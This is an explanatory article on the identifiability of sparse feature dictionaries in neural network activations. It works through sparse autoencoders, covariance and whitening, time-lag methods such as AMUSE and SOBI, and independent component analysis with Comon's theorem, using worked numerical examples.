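# Can Sparse Features Be Uniquely Recovered from Neural Network Activations Alone?

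## What does it mean for features to be identifiable?

Each layer of a neural network turns every token of a text, or every patch of an image, into a list of numbers called an activation vector. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, often write each vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from one large collection. They treat each direction as a concept that the network has learned, such as "French text" or "closing bracket".

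That reading assumes that the collection is the right one. If a very different collection fits the same vectors equally well, the data give no reason to call either one the network's own. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the distribution of the data and the assumptions of the model together allow only one value for it. For feature directions, the question is whether an unlimited supply of activation vectors would leave only one possible collection.

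### The sparse linear model

Let x be an activation vector with n entries. The model is

x ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The matrix D is the dictionary. Its columns d₁, …, dₘ are the feature directions, vectors in the same n-dimensional space as x, and each is supposed to represent one feature. The code z lists how strongly each direction is present in x. Each activation vector has its own code, but all of them share the same dictionary. Most entries of a code are zero. The features with nonzero entries form its support, and a code with at most k nonzero entries is k-sparse. Usually m is larger than n, which makes the dictionary overcomplete. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) used activation vectors with 768 entries, 4,096 feature directions and codes with 40 nonzero entries.

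The linear representation hypothesis is that activations have this form. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) formally defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, such as how positive its sentiment is. The function can be arbitrarily complicated, and only the map from feature values to the activation vector has to be linear.

Some of the evidence comes from vector arithmetic. In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) generated an image of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both together. The sum of an image model's vectors for the first two was close to its vector for the third, but the raw pixels did not add up in this way. Another argument is based on network architecture. In *Toy Models of Superposition*,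 Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued that networks consist mostly of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

Elhage and colleagues also gave the standard account of why m should exceed n. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is puzzling if each feature has its own neuron. They explain this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, but this does little harm if they are rarely active at the same time. One of their small trained networks had only two dimensions for five features. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at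 right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The number of features that fit in a given number of dimensions depends on how they are decoded. Garg and colleagues showed that a single linear map can read every feature approximately if the number of dimensions is proportional to k² log m, and that the near-quadratic dependence on k is unavoidable. A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. With either decoder, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions when k is fixed. These results concern reading features through a known dictionary, but interpretability researchers have to find an unknown one, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats as a separate problem with its own assumptions.

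### One vector, several decompositions

When feature directions are overcomplete, different codes can produce the same vector, even in two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three directions lie 120 degrees apart. A dark red with the code (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with the code (1, 2/3, 2/3) both give the vector (1/3, 0). This happens because the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the vector unchanged.

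Sparsity resolves the ambiguity in this case. If codes are nonnegative and have at most two nonzero entries, salmon is ruled out and dark red is the only code left. Nonnegativity is needed too, because (0, −1/3, −1/3), which also has two nonzero entries, gives (1/3, 0) as well. For all k-sparse codes to be unique, the dictionary must satisfy the spark condition.

So far the dictionary was given. Now suppose that an analyst sees only the points, and that they cover the whole plane. If the three directions are rotated by 30 degrees, every point still lies between two neighbouring directions, so it still has an exact nonnegative code with at most two nonzero entries. Each dictionary gives every point a unique code, but both fit the data perfectly with 2-sparse codes, so the analyst cannot use the fit to tell them apart. If only one feature were ever active at a time, the points would lie on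 three rays from the origin, and the analyst could read the directions off a plot. The two cases differ in which feature combinations occur in the data.

### How a sparse autoencoder fits the model

The usual tool for finding D and z is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on another network's activation vectors. It has two halves. The encoder computes a code, commonly as

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

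where W and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Dz + b, where b is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, on average over the data:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied an early design of this kind to the Pythia language models, using one matrix as the encoder and its transpose as the dictionary. A TopK SAE doesn't need the penalty because it keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero.

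Two properties of this design matter for identifiability. First, the encoder uses one matrix multiplication and a cutoff instead of searching for the best k-sparse code for a given dictionary, which is computationally intractable in general. Second, an SAE returns m directions even when the data have no sparse structure, so getting a dictionary is no evidence that the data have one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) makes the related point that SAE results reflect the tool's assumptions as well as the network's behaviour.

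### The definition and its unavoidable ambiguities

A candidate explanation of the data consists of a dictionary D and a distribution for the codes z, which together imply a distribution for x. The dictionary is identifiable if any two candidates that meet the model's assumptions and imply the same distribution for x have the same dictionary, apart from the order and scaling of its columns. This definition assumes that the exact distribution of x is known, as if from infinitely many activation vectors, so it doesn't depend on a sample size or an algorithm. Identifiability does depend on the model's assumptions. Stricter assumptions allow fewer candidates, so the same data can identify a dictionary under one model but not under another.

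A standard example of non-identifiability is the sum of two independent normal variables. The sum is also normal, and no amount of data on it can show how much of its variance came from each variable.

For the sparse linear model, one line of algebra shows why order and scaling are beyond recovery. Let P be a matrix that reorders the features and S a diagonal matrix with nonzero entries, which rescales them. Then

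Dz = (DPS)(S⁻¹P⁻¹z)

The right-hand side has a different dictionary and a different code, but it always gives the same x. The new code has exactly as many nonzero entries as the old one, so assuming sparsity doesn't help choose between them. Researchers fix the length of each column by convention. Dorrell explains that they have to, because making the columns longer and the coefficients smaller would otherwise lower the penalty without improving anything. Setting the length to one still leaves each column's sign undetermined, but requiring nonnegative codes fixes the sign. The order of the columns remains arbitrary, which is harmless because the numbering of features has no meaning.

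The assumptions have to exclude every other change of dictionary. Elhage and colleagues give the intuition with an example: "cat" and "car" seem to be two features, whereas "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures. In symbols, with d₁ for cat and d₂ for car,

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = ½(z₁ + z₂)(d₁ + d₂) + ½(z₁ − z₂)(d₁ − d₂)

Both sides describe the same vector, but on an input with a cat and no car, the left side has one nonzero coefficient and the right side has two. Sparsity is therefore a reason to choose the left side, as long as the data contain cats without cars. If cats and cars always appeared together and equally strongly, the single direction d₁ + d₂ would represent both with one coefficient, so the mixed dictionary would be sparser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists features that always occur together among the cases that training on reconstruction alone cannot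 reliably separate.

### Dictionary recovery and code recovery

Recovering D does not guarantee recovering z, or vice versa. The turned triangles above have unique codes but an undetermined dictionary. A dictionary can also be determined while the codes are not, most simply when it contains the same direction twice, since the weight can be assigned to either copy. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello proved more generally that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder that uses all the directions can be matched by another encoder that reconstructs the data just as accurately but, with positive probability, activates different features.

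They also measured the gap on synthetic data, generated without noise from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. The SAEs were a TopK variant that allows negative coefficients. Across separate runs, the learned dictionaries matched well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.935 between paired directions, but only about 49% of the features active in either of two matched codes were active in both. When they kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoders with a step-by-step search for sparse codes, the overlap rose to 91%. In this experiment, then, the encoder caused most of the mismatch between codes.

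### Agreement, algorithms and interpretation

Nobody knows the true dictionary for a real network, so researchers often check whether repeated training runs agree. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of identifiability in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Statistical identifiability means that a training procedure gives the same result each time, up to simple transformations. Structural identifiability means that the result matches an unobserved truth about how the data arose.

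Agreement between training runs does not establish that the features are the true ones. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, returns the same perpendicular directions on every run (provided the variances differ), even if the true features are not perpendicular. If two dictionaries of the same size conflict, however, at least one must be wrong. Separately trained SAEs do often disagree, but this does not prove that the dictionary is unidentifiable, because training may have stopped at different poor solutions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose another explanation for some of the variation. If the true dictionary is very large, a small SAE can recover only the features most common in its training data, so SAEs of different sizes or with different training data will recover different parts of it. They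 also concede that a sceptic could take the variation as a sign that no such dictionary exists.

No algorithm can reliably recover the true features if they are not identifiable. Even when they are, an algorithm can fail because it settles on a poor solution or has too little data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) therefore addresses identifiability before its recovery guarantees, arguing that a claim to have learned the true features is meaningless unless those features are identifiable.

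Whether a person can make sense of a feature is a separate question. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from sample texts, then scored the feature by how well the model could use that description to predict its activity on other texts. Klindt and colleagues treat measures of interpretability as a proxy, needed because the true features are unknown, but these measures can mislead. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions.

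Recovering a feature also does not show that the network uses it. Showing that requires an intervention. Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, and the model's score for "s" as the next token fell more than its score for any other token. This is evidence that the feature's direction affects the output, but another dictionary might have divided the same effect differently.

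### Activations without their order

A language model's activation vectors follow the order of the tokens it reads. SAE training normally discards this order, so the SAE receives each vector with no record of which one came before it. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, for example, filled a buffer with the activations of 500,000 tokens, drew training batches from it at random, and refilled it whenever it was half empty.

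"Without temporal structure" means ignoring the order of the activations, as if they had been shuffled. For example, a feature for text inside quotation marks stays on for many tokens in a row, while a feature for commas comes on for one token at a time. If each is active on 5% of tokens, at the same strength, shuffling erases the difference in their timing. Keeping the activations in order would preserve this difference, for instance in the lagged covariance, which is the covariance between a signal and the same signal a fixed number of steps earlier.

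A single activation vector can still contain information about earlier tokens, because language models copy information between positions. The analyst sees that information only as part of the one vector. Even an infinite shuffled sample provides only the joint distribution of the n entries of x at a single position, including their averages, their variances, how they vary together, and the shape of the cloud of points they form.

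## Why is covariance not enough without time order?

The covariance matrix of a collection of activation vectors records how much each vector entry varies and how strongly each pair of entries varies together. It does not depend on the order of the vectors. On its own, the covariance matrix is consistent with infinitely many dictionaries.

Most of the theory here comes from blind source separation, a branch of signal processing that tries to recover unknown signals from their mixtures, such as individual voices from several microphone recordings of a noisy room. Researchers in that field call the entries of the code "sources" and the dictionary D the "mixing matrix". In the classical setting, there are as many sources as measurements, and D is square and invertible.

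### Whitening leaves a rotation undetermined

Subtract the average from every vector, and suppose that the sources are uncorrelated. Their scale is arbitrary, so give each one a variance of one. The covariance of x = Dz is then

C = DDᵀ

Let R be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection), so that RRᵀ = I. The dictionary DR gives the same covariance as D, because (DR)(DR)ᵀ = DRRᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ. Its codes, Rᵀz, are also uncorrelated with unit variance, so DR satisfies the model's assumptions too. Covariance therefore determines the dictionary only up to an orthogonal factor, as Kofidis explains in *Blind Source Separation* (2001).

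Whitening uses all the information in the covariance. It multiplies each vector by V = C^(−1/2), so that y = Vx has the identity matrix as its covariance. The dictionary for the whitened data is Q = VD, and QQᵀ = VCVᵀ = I, so Q is orthogonal. This reduces the number of unknowns in an n × n dictionary from n² to n(n − 1)/2, which is why *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) describes whitening as solving half of the problem. For activation vectors with 768 entries, whitening would cut the unknowns from 589,824 to 294,528, and in two dimensions it leaves one unknown angle.

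Principal component analysis settles the remaining half by convention, since its axes are always perpendicular. These axes match the true feature directions if those directions are also perpendicular and have different variances. Otherwise they usually do not. For example, two uncorrelated unit-variance sources might have the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), at 0 and 45 degrees. The covariance matrix then has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 1 off it, and its eigenvectors lie at about 32 and 122 degrees, so neither matches a source direction. After whitening, the variance is the same in every direction, so principal component analysis cannot single out any axes.

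Covariance constrains an overcomplete dictionary even less. With 4,096 feature directions in 768 dimensions, D has 3,145,728 entries, but the covariance matrix has only 295,296 distinct entries to constrain them. If the sources are correlated, their covariance is also unknown, which adds still more freedom.

Some assumptions about the dictionary can remove the rotation ambiguity. Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, proved that covariance can be enough if each source affects only some of the measurements and the pattern of these connections varies suitably between sources. A rotation would generally make the dictionary's zero entries nonzero. This result relies on a sparse dictionary, whereas SAEs assume sparse codes, which don't require any zeros in D.

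### Finding the rotation from one lag

Now keep the vectors in order, and write y(t) for the whitened vector at step t. Assume that each source is uncorrelated with the others at earlier and later steps as well as at the same step. The lagged covariance at lag τ is then

E[y(t) y(t − τ)ᵀ] = QΛQᵀ

where Λ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the sources' autocorrelations, that is, the correlation of each source with itself τ steps earlier. The right-hand side is an eigendecomposition, so the columns of Q are eigenvectors of a matrix that the analyst can compute.

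Tong and colleagues turned this into an algorithm in 1990 under the name AMUSE (Algorithm for Multiple Unknown Signals Extraction). It has four steps:

1. Whiten the data with V.
2. Choose a lag τ and compute the lagged covariance of the whitened data. An estimate from a finite sample is not exactly symmetric, so average it with its transpose.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of this matrix and use them as the columns of Q.
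4. Recover the sources as Qᵀy and the dictionary as V⁻¹Q.

The eigenvectors are unique, up to sign and order, only if the eigenvalues differ. AMUSE therefore works if no two sources have the same autocorrelation at the chosen lag. As Kofidis notes, the sources need not be independent, because the derivation requires them only to be uncorrelated.

Time order helps only if the sources are uncorrelated with each other across time steps as well as within them. Suppose the first source is pure noise and the second is an exact copy delayed by one step. The two are uncorrelated at any single step, but their symmetrised covariance at lag one has zeros on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, so its eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5. AMUSE would return the sum and difference of the sources instead of the sources themselves, and checking that the eigenvalues are distinct would not detect the error.

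### A worked example with two sources

Let two uncorrelated sources have unit variance and lag-one autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.3. Mix them with a 45-degree rotation:

x₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and x₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The ordinary covariance of x is the identity, so whitening changes nothing and covariance gives no hint of the angle. The lagged covariance at lag one has diagonal entries of (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 and off-diagonal entries of (0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.9, and (−1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.3. Projecting x onto them gives

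(x₁ + x₂)/√2 = z₁ and (x₂ − x₁)/√2 = z₂

The eigenvalues are the two autocorrelations, so they come out of the calculation as well.

If both autocorrelations are 0.5, the lagged covariance is half the identity matrix for any mixing angle. Every direction is then an eigenvector, so the mixing angle cannot be recovered from this matrix.

Shuffling would have the same effect even if the autocorrelations were 0.9 and 0.3. Once the order is random, no vector helps predict the next, and every entry of the expected lagged covariance is zero. In a sample of 10,000 shuffled vectors, the entries would have magnitudes of around 0.01 by chance. An eigenvector routine would still return two perpendicular directions, but they would reflect this sampling noise and change with every new shuffle.

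Nearly equal autocorrelations cause a milder version of the same problem. With autocorrelations of 0.50 and 0.51, the off-diagonal entry is 0.005, which is smaller than the random error in an estimate from 10,000 vectors. Kofidis warns that when the sources' spectra are similar, separation is possible in theory but unreliable in practice.

### Using several lags together

An analyst using AMUSE has to pick a lag without knowing the sources' autocorrelations. Miettinen, Illner and colleagues (2018), in *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices*, illustrate their methods with three simulated sources for which this choice matters. Each new value is a combination of earlier values plus fresh noise, and the rules imply these autocorrelations:

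| Rule, before adding noise | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × the last value + 0.09 × the one before it | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| −0.99 × the value three steps back | 0 | 0 | −0.99 |
| 0.3 × the value two steps back | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The second and third sources both have zero autocorrelation at lag one, so AMUSE can isolate the first source but cannot separate the other two. It could separate all three using lag two or lag three.

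SOBI (Second Order Blind Identification), which Belouchrani and colleagues proposed in 1997, avoids the choice. After whitening, it computes the lagged covariances M₁, …, M_K at K different lags and looks for perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, uₙ that make

Σₖ Σⱼ (uⱼᵀ Mₖ uⱼ)²

as large as possible. The quantity in brackets is the jth diagonal entry of Mₖ in the new coordinates. Rotating a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries, so making the diagonal entries large makes the off-diagonal ones small. SOBI is thus a search for the single rotation that brings all K matrices as close to diagonal as possible. AMUSE is the special case with one lag.

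Using several lags weakens the condition for success. In *Determining the Signal Dimension in Second Order Source Separation*, Virta and Nordhausen (2018) require only that each pair of sources have different autocorrelations at one or more of the lags, so no single lag has to separate all the sources. Suppose three sources have autocorrelations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 at lag one, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 at lag two. The first two sources are tied at lag one and the last two at lag two, but no pair is tied at both.

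Joint diagonalisation is also less sensitive to noisy estimates than methods that use only two matrices. With a finite sample, the estimated matrices almost never share exactly the same eigenvectors, so SOBI diagonalises them all approximately, and their errors partly cancel. A two-matrix method can always diagonalise both matrices exactly, so it fits their errors too. *On the blind source separation of human electroencephalogram by approximate joint diagonalization* (2008) describes this sensitivity to estimation errors as the main weakness of the two-matrix methods.

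Sources that have the same autocorrelation at every lag form a group. Virta and Nordhausen proved that SOBI still separates the groups from one another, and that the leftover mixing between groups shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The rotation within each group stays undetermined. All sources without autocorrelation belong to one such group, which in shuffled data contains every source.

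### More sources than measurements

With m sources in n dimensions and m larger than n, whitening cannot make all the columns of the dictionary perpendicular. The lagged covariances still have a useful form. Each is a weighted sum of the same m matrices,

λ₁(τ)d₁d₁ᵀ + … + λₘ(τ)dₘdₘᵀ

and only the weights, which are the sources' autocovariances, change with the lag. A variant of SOBI called SOBIUM looks for directions that fit all the lags at once.

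*Generic uniqueness of a structured matrix factorization* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2016) proves that, for complex-valued signals with P nonzero lags, the directions of m sources are unique for almost every choice of dictionary and autocovariances if m is at most 2P and at most (n − 1)², where n is the number of measurements. For real-valued signals, the paper quotes an earlier limit of n(n − 1)/2, which assumes at least as many lags as sources. Given enough lags, four measurements would be enough for up to nine complex sources or six real ones.

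For real vectors with 768 entries, the same formula would allow 294,528 sources, far more than the 4,096 directions of the SAEs described earlier. But the condition would also require 4,096 lagged covariances informative enough to tell all those sources apart. Even then, recovering the codes would require another assumption, such as sparsity.

### Why the method works for Gaussian sources

Gaussian sources are the hardest case for shuffled data. If z is a vector of independent Gaussian variables with unit variance, Rz has the same distribution for every orthogonal R, so no statistic of the shuffled data can identify R. Forré stresses in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) that this is a real exception, not an artefact of the proofs.

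If the time order is kept, the analyst can look at pairs of successive vectors. When the sources are Gaussian, a pair (y(t), y(t − 1)) is a Gaussian vector with 2n entries, and its covariance matrix contains the lagged covariance as a block. A rotation changes this block whenever the autocorrelations differ, but leaves the rest of the matrix unchanged. In the worked example, the cloud for single steps is round, but the cloud for pairs is stretched by different amounts along the two source directions. SOBI can therefore separate any number of Gaussian sources, whereas methods for unordered data can handle at most one.

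Weiss (2026) calls this property of the sources temporal diversity in *Distributed Blind Source Separation from Compressed Mixtures*. He also shows that if two dictionaries can't be distinguished from the original signals, they can't be distinguished from compressed signals either, as long as the compression doesn't depend on the unknown dictionary. Shuffling the time order loses information in the same way, and for Gaussian sources no later analysis can recover it.

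Time order cannot separate two Gaussian sources that, once rescaled, depend on their own past and future values in the same way. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (Liu, 2025) states that every rotation of such a pair fits the data equally well. The rotated sequences have exactly the same distribution as the originals, so no choice of lags can distinguish them.

### Variances that change between blocks

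A source with no autocorrelation can still have temporal structure if its variance changes over time. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) treats autocorrelation and changing variance as the two basic kinds of temporal structure that can make sources identifiable.

Suppose two sources have variances of 1.6 and 0.4 in the first half of a recording and 0.4 and 1.6 in the second, so each has an average variance of one. After a 45-degree rotation, the covariance matrix has ones on its diagonal in both halves, but its off-diagonal entry is 0.6 in the first half and −0.6 in the second. The eigenvectors of either half's matrix give the source directions.

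The calculation works only if the analyst knows which vectors belong to which half. Pooling them makes 0.6 and −0.6 cancel, and the covariance is the identity again. Splitting the pooled vectors at random doesn't help, since both new halves would have nearly the same covariance. The labels can be something other than times, such as the person in studies that combine recordings from many people, provided the dictionary is the same for everyone. Shuffling vectors within labelled blocks therefore wouldn't affect this method.

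The pooled points in this example still form a cross, because they are a mixture of two Gaussian clouds stretched along different axes. Higher-order statistics can distinguish this cross from a round cloud, but covariance cannot.

*Large-Sample Properties of Non-Stationary Source Separation for Gaussian Signals* (Bachoc, Muehlmann and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version of this method with many blocks. It whitens the series with the average of the block covariances, then looks for the rotation that best diagonalises them all, as SOBI does with lags. The paper proves that for Gaussian sources the estimate converges to the true answer, up to order and sign, as the number of blocks grows, even if the blocks stay short. The main condition is that, in a share of the blocks that doesn't shrink to zero as more are added, every two sources have variances that differ by at least some fixed amount.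 Two of the four simulated models had no dependence between successive observations, so all the information came from the changing variances and SOBI could not have separated the sources.

Known blocks can also help when the background noise changes. *Robustifying Independent Component Analysis by Adjusting for Group-Wise Stationary Noise* (2018) describes artificial recordings of two singers in which the noise shifts at known times. Its method treated each stretch between those times as a group and separated the voices, while existing methods applied to the whole recording failed.

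### One description for both kinds of information

Ogawa and Matsumoto (2026), in *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage*, describe all these methods by what they leave undetermined. Choose some statistics of the data, and let Aᵢ(D) be the value of the ith one under the dictionary D. The stabilizer is the set of invertible matrices G for which

Aᵢ(DG) = Aᵢ(D) for every i

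The stabilizer contains every change of dictionary that leaves the chosen statistics unchanged. If the only statistic is the ordinary covariance, the stabilizer is the continuous family of all orthogonal matrices. Further statistics can only shrink this set, because each change in it must leave all of them unchanged. The dictionary is identifiable when only a finite set of harmless changes remains.

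In the worked example, rotating the correctly separated sources by an angle θ changes their lag-one covariance from zero to 0.3 sin 2θ in magnitude. Requiring zero covariance therefore leaves only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, which reorder the sources or flip their signs. If both autocorrelations were 0.5, the covariance would be zero for every θ, so it would not rule out any rotation.

Ogawa and Matsumoto also measure how strongly the statistics constrain the dictionary. They apply tiny rotations, record how fast the statistics change under each one, and take the smallest rate. Near zero, this measure behaves like the gap between autocorrelations. In the example, the off-diagonal entry changes at a rate of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

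One experiment simulated three Gaussian sources with lag-one autocorrelations of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, each 100,000 steps long. The measure rose overall as the number of lags increased from one to seven and then levelled off, but the quality of separation hardly changed. One lag was already enough because the three autocorrelations differ. The paper attributes the levelling-off to finite samples, but it would also happen with unlimited data. The autocorrelations at lag τ are 0.2^τ, 0.6^τ and 0.9^τ, and the first two are both close to zero after a few lags, so later lags do little to distinguish those two sources.

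Another experiment used independent successive values and fourth-order statistics, which depend on the shape of the distribution beyond its covariance. The measure collapsed when the sources were exactly Gaussian and rose as their distributions became less Gaussian. Lagged covariances and non-Gaussianity thus remove the same rotations by different means. The underlying lemma is elementary and the paper offers no new test for identifiability, but it clarifies what shuffling loses. In shuffled data, the covariance at every nonzero lag is zero under every candidate dictionary, so lagged covariances remove no rotations from the stabilizer, and only the shape of the distribution can remove any.

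## When do independence and non-Gaussianity fix the directions?

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the shape of the distribution to fix the rotation that whitening leaves undetermined. It assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that knowing the values of some sources gives no information about the others. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, because two uncorrelated sources can still tend to be large on the same tokens.

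### Comon's theorem

Let x = Dz, where D is square and invertible and the sources z are independent and not constant. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that D is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Two Gaussian sources leave the rotation within their plane undetermined. A single Gaussian source causes no such ambiguity, because after whitening its direction must be perpendicular to all the others.

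*Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) proves a result for whitened data. Let y = Qz, where z is the vector of sources and Q is orthogonal. If the entries of y are pairwise independent, Q can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. So if the model holds, an analyst who finds pairwise independent coordinates has found the sources and need not check for dependence among three or more coordinates.

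The proof uses a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953 and 1954. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. For example, if two independent fair coin flips are each worth +1 or −1, their sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent, because the difference must be 0 whenever the sum is 2. For two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, the sum and difference are independent.

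Comon's theorem follows. An orthogonal matrix that does more than reorder the sources and flip their signs has at least two columns with more than one nonzero entry. Each of those columns belongs to a source that contributes to at least two entries of y. If these entries are independent, the source must be Gaussian. At least two sources would then be Gaussian, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

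### A proof by second derivatives

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* contains a shorter proof for sources with smooth densities. Suppose that two candidate explanations both have independent sources with unit variance, z in one and y = Qz in the other. The aim is to show that Q only reorders and flips. Write pᵢ for the density of zᵢ and qᵢ for the ith column of Q. Because z = Qᵀy, the log-density of y is

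log p(y) = log p₁(q₁ᵀy) + … + log pₙ(qₙᵀy)

Differentiating twice gives the matrix QΛQᵀ, where Λ is diagonal and its ith entry is the second derivative of log pᵢ at zᵢ.

The entries of y are independent too, so log p(y) is also a sum of functions, each of one entry of y. The mixed second derivatives of such a sum are zero, so QΛQᵀ is diagonal at every point.

The last step uses non-Gaussianity. The second derivative of a log-density is constant only for a Gaussian, whose log-density is quadratic. For a non-Gaussian source, the second derivative changes with zᵢ, so all the entries of Λ differ at some point, even if one source is Gaussian. At that point QΛQᵀ is a diagonal matrix with distinct eigenvalues, so its only eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. The columns of Q are eigenvectors of this matrix, so each one is a coordinate axis, up to sign.

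AMUSE uses the same fact about eigenvectors, but with autocorrelations instead of second derivatives. Two Gaussian sources with unit variance both have a second derivative of −1 everywhere, so second derivatives can't separate them, just as AMUSE can't separate two sources with equal autocorrelations.

A feature that is exactly zero on most tokens has no smooth density, so this version of the proof does not cover it. The same steps work with characteristic functions, which are Fourier transforms of the distributions. The proof then requires little more than finite variance, conditions that sparse features meet.

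### Kurtosis and FastICA

Comon's theorem guarantees a unique answer without giving a way to find it. The usual methods look for directions along which the data are least Gaussian. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean zero is

E[z⁴]/E[z²]² − 3

It is zero for a Gaussian variable and large for one that is usually near zero but occasionally far from it.

Take a source that is zero with probability 0.9 and standard Gaussian otherwise. Its variance is 0.1 and its fourth moment is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so its excess kurtosis is 0.3/0.01 − 3 = 27. Now rotate two independent sources of this kind by an angle θ, so that one output is z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ. The quantity E[z⁴] − 3E[z²]², called the fourth cumulant, adds up over independent variables, and a weight w multiplies it by w⁴. The variance of the output stays at 0.1, so its excess kurtosis is

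27(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The kurtosis is 27 at 0 degrees, falls to 16.9 at 30 degrees and 13.5 at 45 degrees, and rises back to 27 at 90 degrees. Turning the axes until the kurtosis peaks therefore recovers the original directions.

The contrast is much larger with more sources. An equal mixture of n such sources has an excess kurtosis of 27/n, or about 0.04 for n = 768. This is an example of the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent variables look Gaussian even when the variables themselves do not.

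FastICA, which Aapo Hyvärinen published in 1999, automates the search. It subtracts the mean, whitens the data and starts from a random unit vector w. In the version based on kurtosis, it then repeats the update

w ← E[y(wᵀy)³] − 3w

and rescales w to length one after each step. If the data really are a rotation of independent sources, the effect is easy to follow. Let wᵢ be the weight of source i in the current output and κᵢ its excess kurtosis. The update replaces wᵢ with κᵢwᵢ³. For the two sources above, a start at (0.8, 0.6) gives a ratio of 0.75 between the weights. Cubing takes this to 0.42, then 0.08, then 0.0004, so three steps are enough to isolate the first source. A start at exactly 45 degrees would never move, because the two weights stay equal.

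FastICA finds the directions either one at a time or all in parallel, and keeps them perpendicular in both cases. Most users replace the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly, such as log-cosh, because a few extreme vectors can dominate an estimate of kurtosis.

A non-Gaussian source can also have the same kurtosis as a Gaussian. Suppose a source is 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its variance is 1 and its fourth moment is 3, so its excess kurtosis is zero. Comon's theorem still applies because, as Forré emphasises, identifiability requires only that the sources be non-Gaussian. A method based on kurtosis alone would fail on two such sources even though the data determine the directions.

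### When features are not independent

Features of text are rarely independent. French words tend to occur together, and so do brackets and semicolons. Non-Gaussianity may not help at all when features are dependent, as a small change to the previous example shows. Suppose the two sources are zero on the same 90% of tokens and have independent standard Gaussian strengths on the rest. Each source still has an excess kurtosis of 27, and the two are still uncorrelated. But their joint distribution is now rotationally symmetric, so the excess kurtosis is 27 in every direction and no statistic can recover the axes.

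Correlated features cause a different failure, in which the method returns a clear but wrong answer. Suppose one feature stands for animals and another for dogs. On 80% of tokens neither is active, on 10% only "animal" is active, and on 10% both are, always at strength one. "Dog" has an excess kurtosis of 5.1, but "animal", which is active twice as often, has only 0.25. Searching for the peak can therefore lead FastICA to "dog" first. Its second output has to be uncorrelated with "dog", and the only such combination is

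z_animal − 0.89 z_dog

This output is 1 for other animals and 0.11 for dogs, so an analyst would label it "animals other than dogs". In the dictionary, the direction paired with the "dog" output is now d_dog + 0.89 d_animal. The decomposition reproduces every vector exactly, and both outputs are easy to interpret, but no output represents the general concept of an animal. More data would not help, because ICA always returns uncorrelated outputs and so cannot return both members of a correlated pair.

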